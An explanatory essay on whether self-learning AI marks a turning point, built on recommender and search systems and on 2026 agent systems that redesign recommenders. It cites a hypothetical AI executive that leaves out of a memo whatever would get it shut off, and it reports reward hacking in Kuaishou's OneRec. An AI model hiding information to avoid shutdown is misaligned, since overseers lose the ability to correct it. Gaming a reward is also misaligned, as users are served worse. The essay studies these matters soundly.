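# Do AI systems that learn and act with little human involvement mark a turning point?

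## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few to show a particular person. It might choose the next video, the products at the top of a shop's page, or the order of posts in a feed. A search engine does a similar job, but the person types a request first. The large systems rely on machine learning. Engineers write a program with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing out the rules for what to show. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters until the program's predictions fit records of what people did in the past.

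Recommenders, search engines and similar systems already learn, but people arrange their training. Some people expect a special moment in the development of AI when these systems begin to teach themselves "without heavy human interaction" and people constrain them much less than before. Others agree that people will do less and less of the work, but expect this to happen over a long series of small steps, with no special moment. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from the words, because "human interaction" and "turning point" each have several meanings, and the claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

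### One recommender, run two ways

A hypothetical video site has a recommender that predicts how many minutes each viewer would watch of each candidate video, then shows the ten videos with the highest predictions. If it predicts four minutes for a cooking video and the viewer watches nine, the next training run adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the prediction for similar viewers and similar videos. Over billions of viewings, these adjustments make the predictions good.

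A team of engineers runs all this. They chose to predict minutes watched, though they could have chosen ratings or whether the viewer comes back next week. They decide to train the model on the last ninety days of viewing and to leave out accidental clicks. They test each retrained model on one per cent of viewers, then use the results to decide whether to release it or discard it. Occasionally somebody has an idea for a better model and the team builds it. A separate group keeps a list of things the site must never recommend.

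The same site could also run with most of the engineers gone. The software gathers its own data, partly by showing some viewers videos whose appeal it can't yet predict and recording what happens. It retrains its model every hour and puts the new version live whenever that version does better on the software's own test. It also writes new designs for the model, tries them, and keeps the ones that work best. Viewers might not notice any difference. The claim is that there is an especially important moment somewhere between the first arrangement and this one.

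### The five points where people enter

People enter a learning system at five points.

1. The data. Somebody selects what the system learns from, cleans it, and sometimes labels it by hand. A self-learning system gathers or generates its examples itself.
2. The objective, meaning the quantity that training pushes upward. Here it is minutes watched.
3. The decision to update. Somebody judges whether a newly trained version replaces the old one.
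4. The design: what kind of model it is, how large, and by what procedure it learns.
5. The approval of actions. Somebody says yes before an output takes effect, or at least settles in advance which actions the system may take unasked.

A machine can control some of these five points while people control the others. In the second arrangement, the software has taken over the data, the updates and the design, but it still maximises minutes watched because an engineer set that objective years ago, and the list of forbidden videos still applies. If each point had only two settings, person or machine, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements, and "It teaches itself now" could describe many of them. In practice, each point is a matter of degree.

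An argument can be right about one part of human involvement without applying to the others. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 effective altruists (members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) who doubted that advanced AI threatens human survival, or thought that their movement overemphasized the threat. One of them held that AI systems must stay inside a framework that people build, and improve only "according to fitness functions we design". This claim concerns the objective and the design, and it could be true even if nobody handled the data or the updates.

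Expectations differ most openly over whether people will approve an AI's actions. Another of Trötzmüller's sceptics believed that a human would always look at an AI's solution before implementing it, and couldn't see why anyone would let the same system both find a solution and carry it out. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, expected the reverse in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022). He saw a "huge economic incentive to take humans out of the loop", since people are unruly, messy and unreliable. Duvenaud's view seems to fit recommenders better. People at the video site approved a kind of action in advance, and the software performs it millions of times a day without anyone approving the ten videos on a viewer's screen. The sceptic seems to have had in mind a system more like a consultant, with someone reviewing every proposal.

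Requiring human approval may not give people much control. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist, the interviewer Vael Gates described an imaginary AI chief executive that needs human approval for every big plan. The humans have asked for a one-page memo. The system has far more information than fits on a page, and it leaves out the information that would lead them to refuse the plan and shut the system off. The humans read the memo and sign, so they have been formally involved without affecting the result. Human involvement is therefore better measured by how often a person could have changed the result, and had the information to see why they might want to, than by the number of signatures.

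### Users are not overseers

The phrase "without heavy human interaction" covers both user feedback and human direction, which need separate names. User feedback is what users do (clicking, watching, rating) when it serves as training data. Human direction consists of the decisions developers and overseers make about the system's objective, design, updates and permitted actions.

Whether an AI system works without heavy human interaction depends on whether we count its users or its developers. The video recommender with most of its engineers gone needs very little direction, but it learns only from its users, mostly without their knowing it. If they stayed away for a month, it would have nothing new to learn from. A chess program that improves by playing against itself needs no users, but its developers fixed the rules, told it what counts as winning and decided when to stop the training.

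(The word "feedback" makes this worse. In the neuroscientist's interview, Gates imagines a safer kind of AI that is "very frequently checking in on human feedback", and the neuroscientist worries about an inscrutable system "operating on limited human feedback". Both are talking about the judgement of a supervisor, which is direction. A recommender with a billion viewers has all the user feedback it could want, and could still be just the kind of system the neuroscientist was worried about.)

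The distinction also matters for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial. The system does something and receives a number called a reward, and actions that bring more reward become more likely. Nobody shows the system the right answer, but how much human help it needs depends on where the reward comes from. If the video recommender learns this way, the action is the list of ten videos and the reward is the minutes watched, so the viewers supply it. If the system writes computer code, another program can run the code and check whether it works, so thousands of trials can take place with no person involved. A program or rule that checks results automatically is called a verifier.

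Most expectations of a sudden change depend on recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The process reinforces itself only if the improvements make the systems better at building AI. The video recommender that redesigns its own model might not be an example, because getting better at picking videos doesn't make software any better at designing recommenders.

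One of Trötzmüller's interviewees objected, roughly, that an AI trained at one thing gets better at that thing but doesn't "take the reins and make itself better at the other things". This is a good objection for a recommender, but a much weaker one for a system trained to write software and run experiments, because those are largely the skills it would need to redesign itself. The interviewee was also describing the systems of 2022, so the objection needs checking against what software agents have done since.

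### A jump above the trend

The strictest meaning of "turning point" is a jump in performance. Progress in AI is fast anyway, so a large gain by itself proves little; the gain has to be large against what people would have expected for that date. The usual way to express this is in years of earlier progress:

years jumped = (gain beyond the trend) ÷ (gain per year on the trend)

A discontinuity is a single step that delivers many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a score has risen 2 points a year for a long time and now stands at 40. At that rate it would reach 42 next year, but a new system scores 72 instead. That is 30 points above the trend, or 15 years of progress at the old rate. How many years count as "many" is a convention, so anyone who uses the word "discontinuity" should say how many they mean.

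The same 30 points on a score that had been rising 10 points a year would be a jump of three years, which hardly anyone would call a turning point. When a quantity grows by doubling, the calculation uses doublings instead of points. If the quantity doubles every year and a new system reaches eight times the expected value, it is three doublings, or three years, ahead.

Faster progress is a different thing from a jump. Suppose that once the engineers have gone, the score starts to rise 6 points a year instead of 2. No single year brings more than two extra years of progress. After ten years, though, the score stands 40 points above the old trend, twenty years ahead of it. The removal of people would then have mattered enormously, with no discontinuity anywhere. (It would look like one to anybody who had measured only at the beginning and the end of the decade, so a jump between two widely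 spaced measurements is weak evidence.)

The claim about self-learning systems also requires more than a jump. The jump has to result from people leaving one of the five points. If the engineers stop choosing the data in the same month that the company triples its computing power, no one can tell from the score alone which change caused the jump. The evidence to look for is a comparison of the same model trained twice with the same computing power, once on data that people chose and once on data that it gathered itself.

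Whether progress looks like a turning point can also depend on what is measured. In the Future of Humanity Institute's podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel describes progress in which a machine first beats the best human at chess in one year, first beats a typical human at recognising certain kinds of images in another, and so on. Each of these events has a date, but the share of human tasks that machines can perform rises gradually. For example, if there are 100 tasks and machines pass people at five of them each year, every task has a year in which machines overtake people, while the total rises steadily by five tasks a year for twenty years.

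Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, go further in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. They deny that humans and machines climb a "single ladder", since AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that a child can do. If they're right, nobody will ever observe machines overtaking people in general, because there is no single overall ability on which to compare them. There could still be a jump on a particular measure, but anyone who reports one has to name the measure.

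Whether human involvement appears to end suddenly or gradually depends on how it is measured. Suppose the share of the video recommender's updates that an engineer reviews falls from 100 per cent to zero, by ten percentage points a year. An observer who tracks that share would correctly report a gradual decline, and one who tracks only whether anyone still reviews updates would correctly report a sudden change when the reviews stop after ten years.

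### A new kind of behaviour

A turning point could also be a change in what a system does, whatever happens to its scores. The video recommender used to choose videos to suit people's existing tastes. Suppose that once it begins gathering its own data and updating itself, it shows sequences of videos that shift those tastes toward whatever keeps people watching longest. Minutes watched might rise only slightly, but the relation between the software and its viewers would be quite different.

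An apparently new behaviour in a system that learns with little human involvement would support the claim only if two conditions held. First, earlier versions must have lacked the behaviour, which takes a thorough search to establish. A behaviour that once appeared in one of every ten thousand sessions and now appears in one of every hundred has become more common, but it isn't new. Second, the behaviour should be absent, or much rarer, in an otherwise identical system whose updates people still control. Without that comparison, we couldn't rule out a larger model or a badly chosen objective as the cause.

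The anonymous neuroscientist comes fairly close to the claim in this sense, holding that general intelligence would first require a system that is "learning and perceiving at the same time", probably one with a body. But this makes continuous learning a condition for general intelligence, which is weaker than a trigger, because a system could learn continuously without becoming generally intelligent. The neuroscientist also thought that many separate technical advances were still missing and that any one of them could fail, so the remark gives little support to the idea of a single decisive moment.

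### Losing the ability to correct the system

In the remaining sense, a turning point has come when people can no longer change the system's objective, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. The system's performance may not change at all when this happens.

People often confuse how fast AI is advancing with whether humans still control it. One commentator in The Week's article agrees that AI is advancing unusually fast and is reshaping work and research, but sees "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control". These views are compatible because rapid progress doesn't imply a loss of control.

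In AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave gradual change as his first reason for optimism. Gradual change "allows you to correct the AI system online" (while it is running), and systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could wipe people out. Duvenaud described how gradual change might still end badly. In his scenario, people realize that opaque systems make most of society's decisions, but by then "it's too late to stop it" because competitors crush anyone who resists, a complete shutdown would wreck the economy, and those who have benefited push objectors aside.

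They differ on whether the people who see the small failures will still be able and willing to act on them. Shah's argument holds only as long as people have authority over the objective and the updates. Gradual change gives them time to act, but it doesn't ensure that they keep that authority.

Evidence of lost control would come from failed attempts to correct a system. Engineers might change the objective and see no change in behaviour, or restore last year's model only for the current one to override them. Those technical failures would be easy to recognise, but an economic loss of control is harder to see. If nine-tenths of the site's viewing comes through the recommender, no manager will switch it off, even though the off switch works. The potential loss may have grown for years, and nobody learns that it has become too large until there's a reason to switch the recommender off. People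 could therefore lose the ability to correct a system long before they find out, and only the discovery would feel like a turning point.

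## How do search and recommender systems learn, and where do people still decide?

A large recommender has a fraction of a second to choose from millions of items. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, whose two main feeds have 400 million daily users, has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in less than half a second, according to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Running the best model on every item at that speed would take too much computation for any company. Engineers therefore build a chain of stages, in which early stages use little computation to discard nearly all the items and later ones use more to rank the rest.

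### From millions of posts to one screen

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed and a description of each stage. The first stage selects candidate posts. One program fetches recent posts from the accounts a person follows. Another searches everyone else's posts. It turns the person's history into a list of numbers and each post into a list of the same length, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked.

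Next, a neural network predicts what the person would do with each remaining post. It outputs fifteen probabilities, including the chance of a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. A formula turns them into one number:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × probability of the action)

The system learns the probabilities, but someone has to choose the weights, which express how much each action should count. Suppose a much simpler feed uses only three actions, and an engineer sets the weights at 1 for a click, 1 for a like and −100 for a report.

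| | Click | Like | Report | Score | Score without the report penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Post A loses because the one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report it, multiplied by a weight of −100, takes 0.10 off its score (0.20 + 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.12). Without that penalty it would score 0.22 and win easily. The two posts tie at a weight of −80, so an engineer can reverse their order by changing the weight from −100 to −70, without retraining anything. She can't work out the right weight from viewing records, because they show how often people report posts, not how bad a report is. She could have software fit the weight to a larger goal, such as whether people come back next month, but somebody would still have to choose that goal.

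Real weights can be just as lopsided. The newsletter article *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weights in Twitter's 2023 code as roughly −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. With those weights, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a report cancels out about a 1-in-200 chance of such a reply. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms also change their weights frequently, and Twitter had already updated its published file once by the time that article was written.

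After scoring posts, X's software re-ranks them. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so that one account doesn't fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. It then sorts the posts and takes the top ones. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

In a system that learns from its users, the software also logs what it showed and what each person did. Retraining on the log adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit the new records. If viewers lose interest in posts like A, the predicted probability of a click on A might fall from 0.20 to 0.15, but the −100 doesn't change until somebody edits it.

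### Learning only from what it showed

The log covers only the videos each viewer was shown. If the video site from the earlier example has never shown a viewer a gardening video, it has no record of whether she would have watched one. A recommender that always shows the videos with the highest predictions may never show her one, and its records would then never contain evidence that this was a mistake.

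The remedy is exploration, which means showing some items partly to find out how people respond. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube did this. The software took a shortlist of the most promising videos, always included the top few, and filled the remaining places at random from the rest, with better odds for videos that the model rated higher. The researchers ruled out picking at random from all of YouTube's videos because that would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations.

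Chen and colleagues then tested whether the extra information helped. Ninety-five per cent of users got the usual fixed choice of top videos, and 5 per cent got the lottery version. One model learned only from users with the fixed choice, while a second learned from the same amount of data, a small part of which came from the lottery group. The second model raised viewing time by 0.07 per cent. The gain was tiny but statistically significant, and they expected a larger one from a full launch because so little of the data in the test came from the lottery.

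Exploration doesn't cure the bias in the records that already exist. YouTube's team wanted to train the recommender by reinforcement learning. A policy, in this setting, is the rule that gives each video a probability of being shown to a user in a given state. The method they used, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters in this direction:

∇J = average of [ R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to move the parameters to increase it. The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy shows video a to a user in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes this choice more probable. R is the reward that followed, which YouTube's team added up over the next four to ten hours. Each recommendation in the log therefore moves the parameters toward making the same choice again, and a larger reward moves them further.

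The formula works only if the policy that produced the log is the same one that the team is training. At YouTube, older versions of the policy and several quite different recommenders had produced most of the log. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show what goes wrong. It has ten items, numbered 1 to 10, and each item's reward equals its number. The old policy favours the low-reward items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. If training ignores this, the new policy shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It therefore shows items 5 and 6 most often, at about 14 per cent each, and items 1 and 10 least often, at under 5 per cent each. The average reward rises from 4 to 5.5, but always choosing item 10 would bring 10.

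The correction is to multiply each record by a ratio:

∇J ≈ average over the log of [ (π(a | s) ÷ β(a | s)) × R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

β(a | s) is the probability that the old policies would have shown that video. If the old ones showed it to one user in a hundred and the new one would show it to five in a hundred, each record of it counts five times. With this change, the simulated policy finds item 10 however skewed the log is. (The formula is still an approximation, since it corrects for the choice of video but not for the way earlier choices changed the user's state.)

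YouTube had no record of β, and the team didn't control all the recommenders involved, so they trained a second model to estimate it from the log. They also capped the ratio at about 20, because a rare video that happened to please one viewer could otherwise dominate training. When they raised the cap to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52 per cent.

On the live site, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. People watched 0.53 per cent more videos, with no significant change in viewing time. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 per cent. These gains can't be added together, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

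Recommenders still face the same limitation as in the older YouTube work. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses a system that can train only on records another policy produced, and extends the ratio over several steps of a user's session. Unlike a chess program that plays against itself, a recommender has no reliable substitute for its users. As Chen and colleagues wrote, finding out the reward "requires giving a real recommendation to a real user".

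### From daily retraining to updates every minute

YouTube's system gathered data for several hours between releases of a new version. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made this delay much shorter. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) described a recommender that keeps training after release, which they call online training.

When a user opens a page, the software records what it knows about the user and the items on offer. If the user clicks, it records the click in a separate stream. Another program matches the two records to produce a training example. A person may see a product on Monday and buy it on Thursday, so this program keeps older records on disk until the action arrives. The training machines use each example to adjust their copy of the model, then send the changed parameters to the machines that serve users.

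A full copy of the model takes up several terabytes, far too much to send every minute. But most of it consists of numbers that belong to particular users and items, and only a few of those change in a given minute. Liu and colleagues sent only the changed numbers, about once a minute, and once a day updated the network that all users share. Nobody can review the minute-by-minute updates before they take effect, but people decided beforehand how often to update and what loss to accept if a machine failed.

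Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of frequent updates by the chance that a model ranks an advertisement somebody clicked above one that nobody clicked. On a public set of advertising data, a model that stayed fixed after its first training scored about 79.4 per cent. With updates every five hours it scored 79.66 per cent, with hourly updates 79.78 and with half-hourly updates 79.80. The gains shrank as updates became more frequent, and no interval produced a sudden improvement.

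A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models gave very different results from the public data, with improvements of 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues reported only the percentages, without the underlying scores, and didn't explain the difference. The test is good evidence that fresh data can matter a great deal in a live system, but weaker evidence of how much.

Online training automated only the updates to the model's parameters, which the software could change by the minute. People still decided when to change the model's structure. When ByteDance's engineers did so, they trained the new version on stored historical data before letting it learn from live traffic.

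### Google Search added learning in layers

Search took longer to move from hand-written rules to learned ones. Google recalls in *How AI powers great search results* that its early systems only looked for matching words, so a search for "pziza" found only pages with the same misspelling. Engineers then wrote rules for common typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key.

Google launched RankBrain, its first deep-learning system in Search, in 2015. RankBrain relates words to concepts, so someone who searches for the "consumer at the highest level of a food chain" can find pages about apex predators. Google researcher Greg Corrado contrasted it with the hundreds of other signals that decided the order of results. Those came from the insights of human specialists, he said in Claims Journal's *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (2015), "but there's no learning".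 Within a few months, RankBrain had become one of the three most important signals.

Search Engine Land's *Meet RankBrain* noted at the time that Google hadn't replaced its whole ranking algorithm, though some headlines treated RankBrain as a turning point. RankBrain also spread in stages, handling roughly 15 per cent of queries when it arrived and considerably more later, according to Firstpost's *Google's RankBrain algorithm has been unleashed on the web*.

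Google added neural matching in 2018 to compare the broad meaning of a query with that of a whole page. BERT, added in 2019, takes account of how words combine, including small ones. For "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", it recognises that the searcher wants to collect another person's medicine. Google calls BERT "a huge step change in natural language understanding", but doesn't link that change to any reduction in human involvement. The older algorithms stayed in service alongside the new models, each with its own job, and some improved because engineers retrained them with BERT. Google at first kept MUM, a still larger model, out of general ranking and promised a "rigorous evaluation process" for every use.

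### Have Kuaishou and X removed the hand-built parts?

Two more recent systems come closer to a complete break with earlier designs, at least as their makers describe them. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the chain of stages with a single model that generates recommendations much as a chatbot generates words. The paper *OneRec* introduced the design in February 2025. Each video gets a three-symbol code that reflects its content and who watches it, and the model writes out the codes of the videos it recommends.

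The old chain needed constant repair. Kuaishou had hundreds of competing goals for viewers, creators and the business, and its engineers added rules for them at different stages. Rules at one stage caused problems at another, so the engineers added fixes and the system grew. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), which gives an outside account of OneRec, says that merging the stages cuts engineering costs and lets a single objective guide the whole system.

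OneRec starts by learning from videos that the old recommender showed, so it has no record of how users would have reacted to the videos that weren't shown. To address this, the team has the model generate 512 recommendations for 1 per cent of users. A separate reward model predicts from past behaviour how much the user would like each one, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Nobody has to watch the recommended videos, but the system is then learning from predicted reactions, which can be wrong.

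The team compared two ways of generating the model's practice recommendations. In one, a fixed earlier copy of the model generated them. In the other, the current model did, so it learned from its own latest output, which in the report's words "allows the model to continuously teach itself". The reward model's predicted viewing score rose by 5.61 per cent. With real users, watch time rose by 0.79 per cent and time in the app by only 0.04 per cent, well below the 0.1 per cent that Kuaishou treats as significant. The team blamed "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to raise the score in ways that didn't serve viewers equally well. In this test, then, the quality of the objective that people had set limited the model's self-teaching.

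*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), published six months after the first paper, describes a partial return to training the model on feedback from real users. The gains were larger when the data included responses to OneRec's own recommendations. *OneMall* (2026) has since extended the approach to Kuaishou's shopping business.

Kuaishou used to combine predicted clicks, likes and watch time with weights that engineers tuned by hand, as in the example of posts A and B. Its newer system, described in *OneRec Technical Report*, instead uses a neural network to learn a combined score for each user. But the team still sets a weight for each kind of action when it trains that network, and adjusts those weights to favour one goal or another.

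People also choose the model's inputs, which include the user's age and gender, the last 20 interactions and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. When the team cut the inputs to the identities of 256 videos the user had responded well to, the combined score fell from 0.0966 to 0.0749.

Without the usual filters, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, accounts that repackage other people's clips. The engineers chose a maximum share for such videos and built it into the system's objective by reducing the reward for any excess. This lowered the videos' exposure by 9.59 per cent.

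X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its feed. Heuristics here are rules of thumb that people wrote into the code. The 2023 version had hundreds of hand-engineered features, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The new version uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to work out from a person's past actions which posts are relevant.

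The word "most" matters, however, because X lists twelve filters that remain, along with the weighted score, the rule against repetitive authors and the adjustment for posts from outside a person's network. Elsewhere in the same description, X makes the narrower claim that it does no manual feature engineering "for content relevance". The May 2026 release added components that attach engagement counts, language codes and mutual-follow scores to posts. X doesn't say whether the ranking model uses this data, but people decided to collect it.

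Outsiders can check only part of this. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported in January that X had promised monthly updates with notes for developers. The code released in May includes only a miniature version of the model, and X's description gives the scoring formula but not the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, because the release left the role of the company's Grok model in ranking unclear. Elon Musk says that "purely AI" has driven the feed since November. That is an exaggeration by X's own description, and Social Media Today questioned whether the results had improved.

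### What people have handed over

The approval of individual results has always been automatic. Nobody at Google checked each page of results, even when the software only matched words. People instead limit the outputs in advance with filters and blocked categories, and they have continued to do so through every change of model.

The supply of data was largely automatic by 2018, when YouTube's recommender was training continuously on events less than a day old. Kuaishou now processes about 18 billion examples a day, far more than people could label by hand. Engineers still decide what counts as an example. Kuaishou's team, for instance, drops the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play time before one stage of training, though it could have chosen a different cutoff.

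By 2022, software at ByteDance was changing model parameters minute by minute, but people still decide whether to adopt a new kind of model. Kuaishou, for example, tried its OneRec model on 5 per cent of traffic for a week before extending it to about a quarter of all requests.

People still do most of the design of search and recommender systems, though that would change if software agents took over the engineers' work. But people now write fewer of the ranking rules themselves. At Google and X, learned models do much of what specialists once wrote as rules, although engineers chose those models and their training methods.

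The objective has moved least. Kuaishou's engineers tried rewarding their model for predicted viewing alone, and watch time rose by about 5 per cent over the old system while the number of videos people watched fell by around 15 per cent. The team decided that this wasn't good recommendation and went over to the combined score. A model that maximises viewing has no way to reach that verdict, because by its own measure it was doing well. (Whether such a system also changes what its users want is a separate matter.)

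None of these companies reported an abrupt change when people handed over one of these tasks. OneRec on its own changed time in the app by 0.01 per cent on Kuaishou's main feed, and likes fell by 2 per cent. When the reward model chose among OneRec's suggestions, time in the app rose by 0.54 per cent on the main feed and 1.24 per cent on the second feed. Changes of that size are worth a lot of money to Kuaishou, but hardly any viewer would notice them.

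This is weaker evidence against a discontinuity than it looks. Companies test a new system against the one it replaces, and these papers don't report how fast the same measures had been improving, so readers can't tell how many years of earlier progress the gains equal. There is also a large exception in Kuaishou's local services business, where OneRec raised the value of sales by 21 per cent and took over all the traffic. But OneRec changed the architecture, training method and amount of computing together, so the sales figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from leaving more to the software.

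## What happens when software agents do the engineers' work?

In 2026 several companies reported that they had handed part of the design of their recommenders to software agents. An agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. It can read a company's code, change it, start a training run, look at the results and choose what to try next. Among systems in real use, these recommenders come closest to the imaginary video site that runs with most of its engineers gone.

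### YouTube's two agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, give the fullest account. They treat the engineers' job at YouTube as a search wrapped around ordinary training:

best Φ = the Φ that makes M(θ*(Φ)) highest, within a limit on cost

Φ is the configuration engineers choose before training starts, which consists of the network's structure, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the reward. θ*(Φ) is the model that training produces from Φ. M is the set of business measures YouTube ultimately cares about, which are meant to reflect users' long-term satisfaction. Software has found θ for years, but people searched for Φ slowly, by trial and error, because only a live test lasting days or weeks can measure M.

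YouTube's offline agent avoids most of the waiting by using substitutes for M that are faster to measure. It wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs or score finished ones. It prompts a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to act as one of three specialists. One works on the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, and another works on the network's structure. Both judge a change by how much it reduces the network's prediction error on recorded data.

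The remaining specialist agent rewrites the reward. Prediction error can't guide it, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, and so will make smaller errors. Instead, the agent searches the viewing logs for patterns (whether people watch shared videos for longer, for example), writes a new reward formula, and checks how well the resulting model picks out videos that people then watch for a long time.

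The online agent runs once a day. It reads a shared journal of the configurations tried so far, with their offline scores and any live results, and ranks the candidates. It sends live traffic to the top few and ends the tests of any that have dropped out of that group. The live results go into the journal, which helps the offline agent avoid the kinds of changes that looked good on recorded data but failed with users.

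The journal was essential. Wang and colleagues ran several versions of the offline agent on one task, six times each, with 70 ideas per run. The version that saw no history did worst, and a smaller Gemini model with the full history did nearly as badly. Without guidance, the agent would propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11, so the engineers told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

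### Small gains from many experiments

Seven of the agents' changes produced these live results. Wang and colleagues don't name the measures. "No clear change" means the result could be due to chance.

| Change | YouTube as a whole | The part of YouTube tested |
|---|---|---|
| New procedure for adjusting parameters | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| Training made four times faster | no clear change | no clear change |
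| Training made twice as fast again | no clear change | +0.09% |
| A "gate" that lets one part of the network scale another | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Refinement of the gate | no clear change | +0.12% |
| Reward with a new signal | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% | +0.21% |

The new signal in the reward indicates whether a user is actively engaging with the site. Engineers had failed for several months to find settings that improved both measures at once, and the agent found them in two weeks. On a different part of YouTube, the agents replaced the network with an existing design called Wide & Deep and raised the local measure by 1.10 per cent, by far their largest gain.

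Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' changes with every launch engineers had made on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months. On average, the agents' changes beat 64 per cent of those launches on the YouTube-wide measure and 73 per cent on the local one. A typical agent change was therefore well within the range of what engineers were already achieving.

The number of experiments changed much more. Engineers ran between one and ten a week, and the agents run about a hundred. The language model cost only about $20,000 over six months. But training a model takes the same computing power whether an agent or an engineer runs the experiment, so ten times as many experiments need roughly ten times as much. We don't know how many launches the engineers would have managed with the same machines and enough people to use them.

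People still supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. But unlike the companies in the previous section, they let the agent change the recommender's objective, which it does when it rewrites the reward. YouTube's engineers keep control one level up, because they chose M and wrote limits on other measures into the online agent's instructions. If M is a poor guide to what is good for viewers, a faster search will find better ways to raise M without necessarily helping viewers.

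### How far does "without human intervention" reach?

A team at Alibaba's international shopping business makes a bolder claim. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for "continuous model self-evolution without human intervention". It has four agents. A research agent reads papers and past results and proposes a change, and a code agent writes it and trains the model. An orchestrator runs the loop and records each round's idea, edited code, training log, scores and verdict in a memory. The fourth agent, a "skill evolver", turns recent successes and failures into general advice every five rounds.

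Each piece of advice, or skill, includes when it applies, what to do and which past rounds support it. Skill 12 is about the wrong answers that a recommender trains on, which are items the user didn't choose. Its advice is to stop drawing these items at random if the score has been stuck for three rounds, and to favour popular ones, which are harder to tell apart from the right answer. The agents followed this advice in round 27. It raised recall, the share of cases in which the item a user chose appears among the top ten, by 2.31 per cent. This was the largest gain of any round in the 50-round run.

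The system does get better at improving recommenders. Mu and colleagues found that the final recall was 2.10 per cent lower with the skill library frozen, 3.50 per cent lower without the memory, and 1.58 per cent lower without outside papers. These gains are useful but hardly explosive. The advice is also only text, and the language model that reads it, Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same throughout.

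On recorded data, the finished models beat the strongest competitors by 2 to 5.5 per cent. In a seven-day live test, with a fifth of users in each group, one of the models raised advertising revenue by 1.85 per cent and the click rate by 1.02 per cent.

The phrase "without human intervention" refers to the loop from idea to offline score. People chose the starting models, data, scores and stopping rules, and they ran the live test after the loop had ended. YouTube's agents have more freedom with live tests, which they start and stop themselves.

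### What became of 374 ideas at Kuaishou

Ideas that succeed on recorded data often don't succeed with users, as Kuaishou's figures show. In *AgentX*, Lao, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed three copies of their agent system for three weeks. The copies produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed automatic checks and human review. Of those, 100 became working code in a live test, and 10 did well enough to launch.

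One of the ten began as a proposal to favour videos that people share, save or replay:

new score = old score × (1 + β × P)

P is the prediction that people will do these things and β is a fixed weight. In the live test, watch time rose by only 0.021 per cent, which could have been chance, and use among 18-to-30-year-olds fell. The evaluation agent suggested that bait videos also get shared and replayed. The next version ignored P below a threshold, varied the weight according to how active the user was, and started from a score aimed at viewing time. Watch time then rose by 0.071 per cent. Engineers also work this way, using the results of one test to revise the next version.

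Lao and colleagues compared each worker with an engineer using the old methods. The engineer's ideas were nearly twice as likely to launch (5.1 per cent against 2.7 per cent), but the worker ran 12 experiments at once and the engineer 1.5. Per week, the worker added 3.7 times as much to the time people spend in the app, although its average launch added less. The published figures imply that an engineer's launch added about 0.21 per cent to app time and an AgentX launch on the main feed about 0.07 per cent. Together, the three workers added about as much per week as eleven engineers.

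Thirty workers might not match a hundred and ten engineers. Lao and colleagues expect output to rise almost in line with the number of workers, because ideas don't have to compete for a shared resource. But almost 65 per cent of the ideas on their own list of rejections failed because another experiment was already using, or had reserved, the setting to be changed. More workers would presumably cause more of these clashes. Launches did rise from two a week to five over the new system's first three weeks, but that period is a poor guide to later growth.

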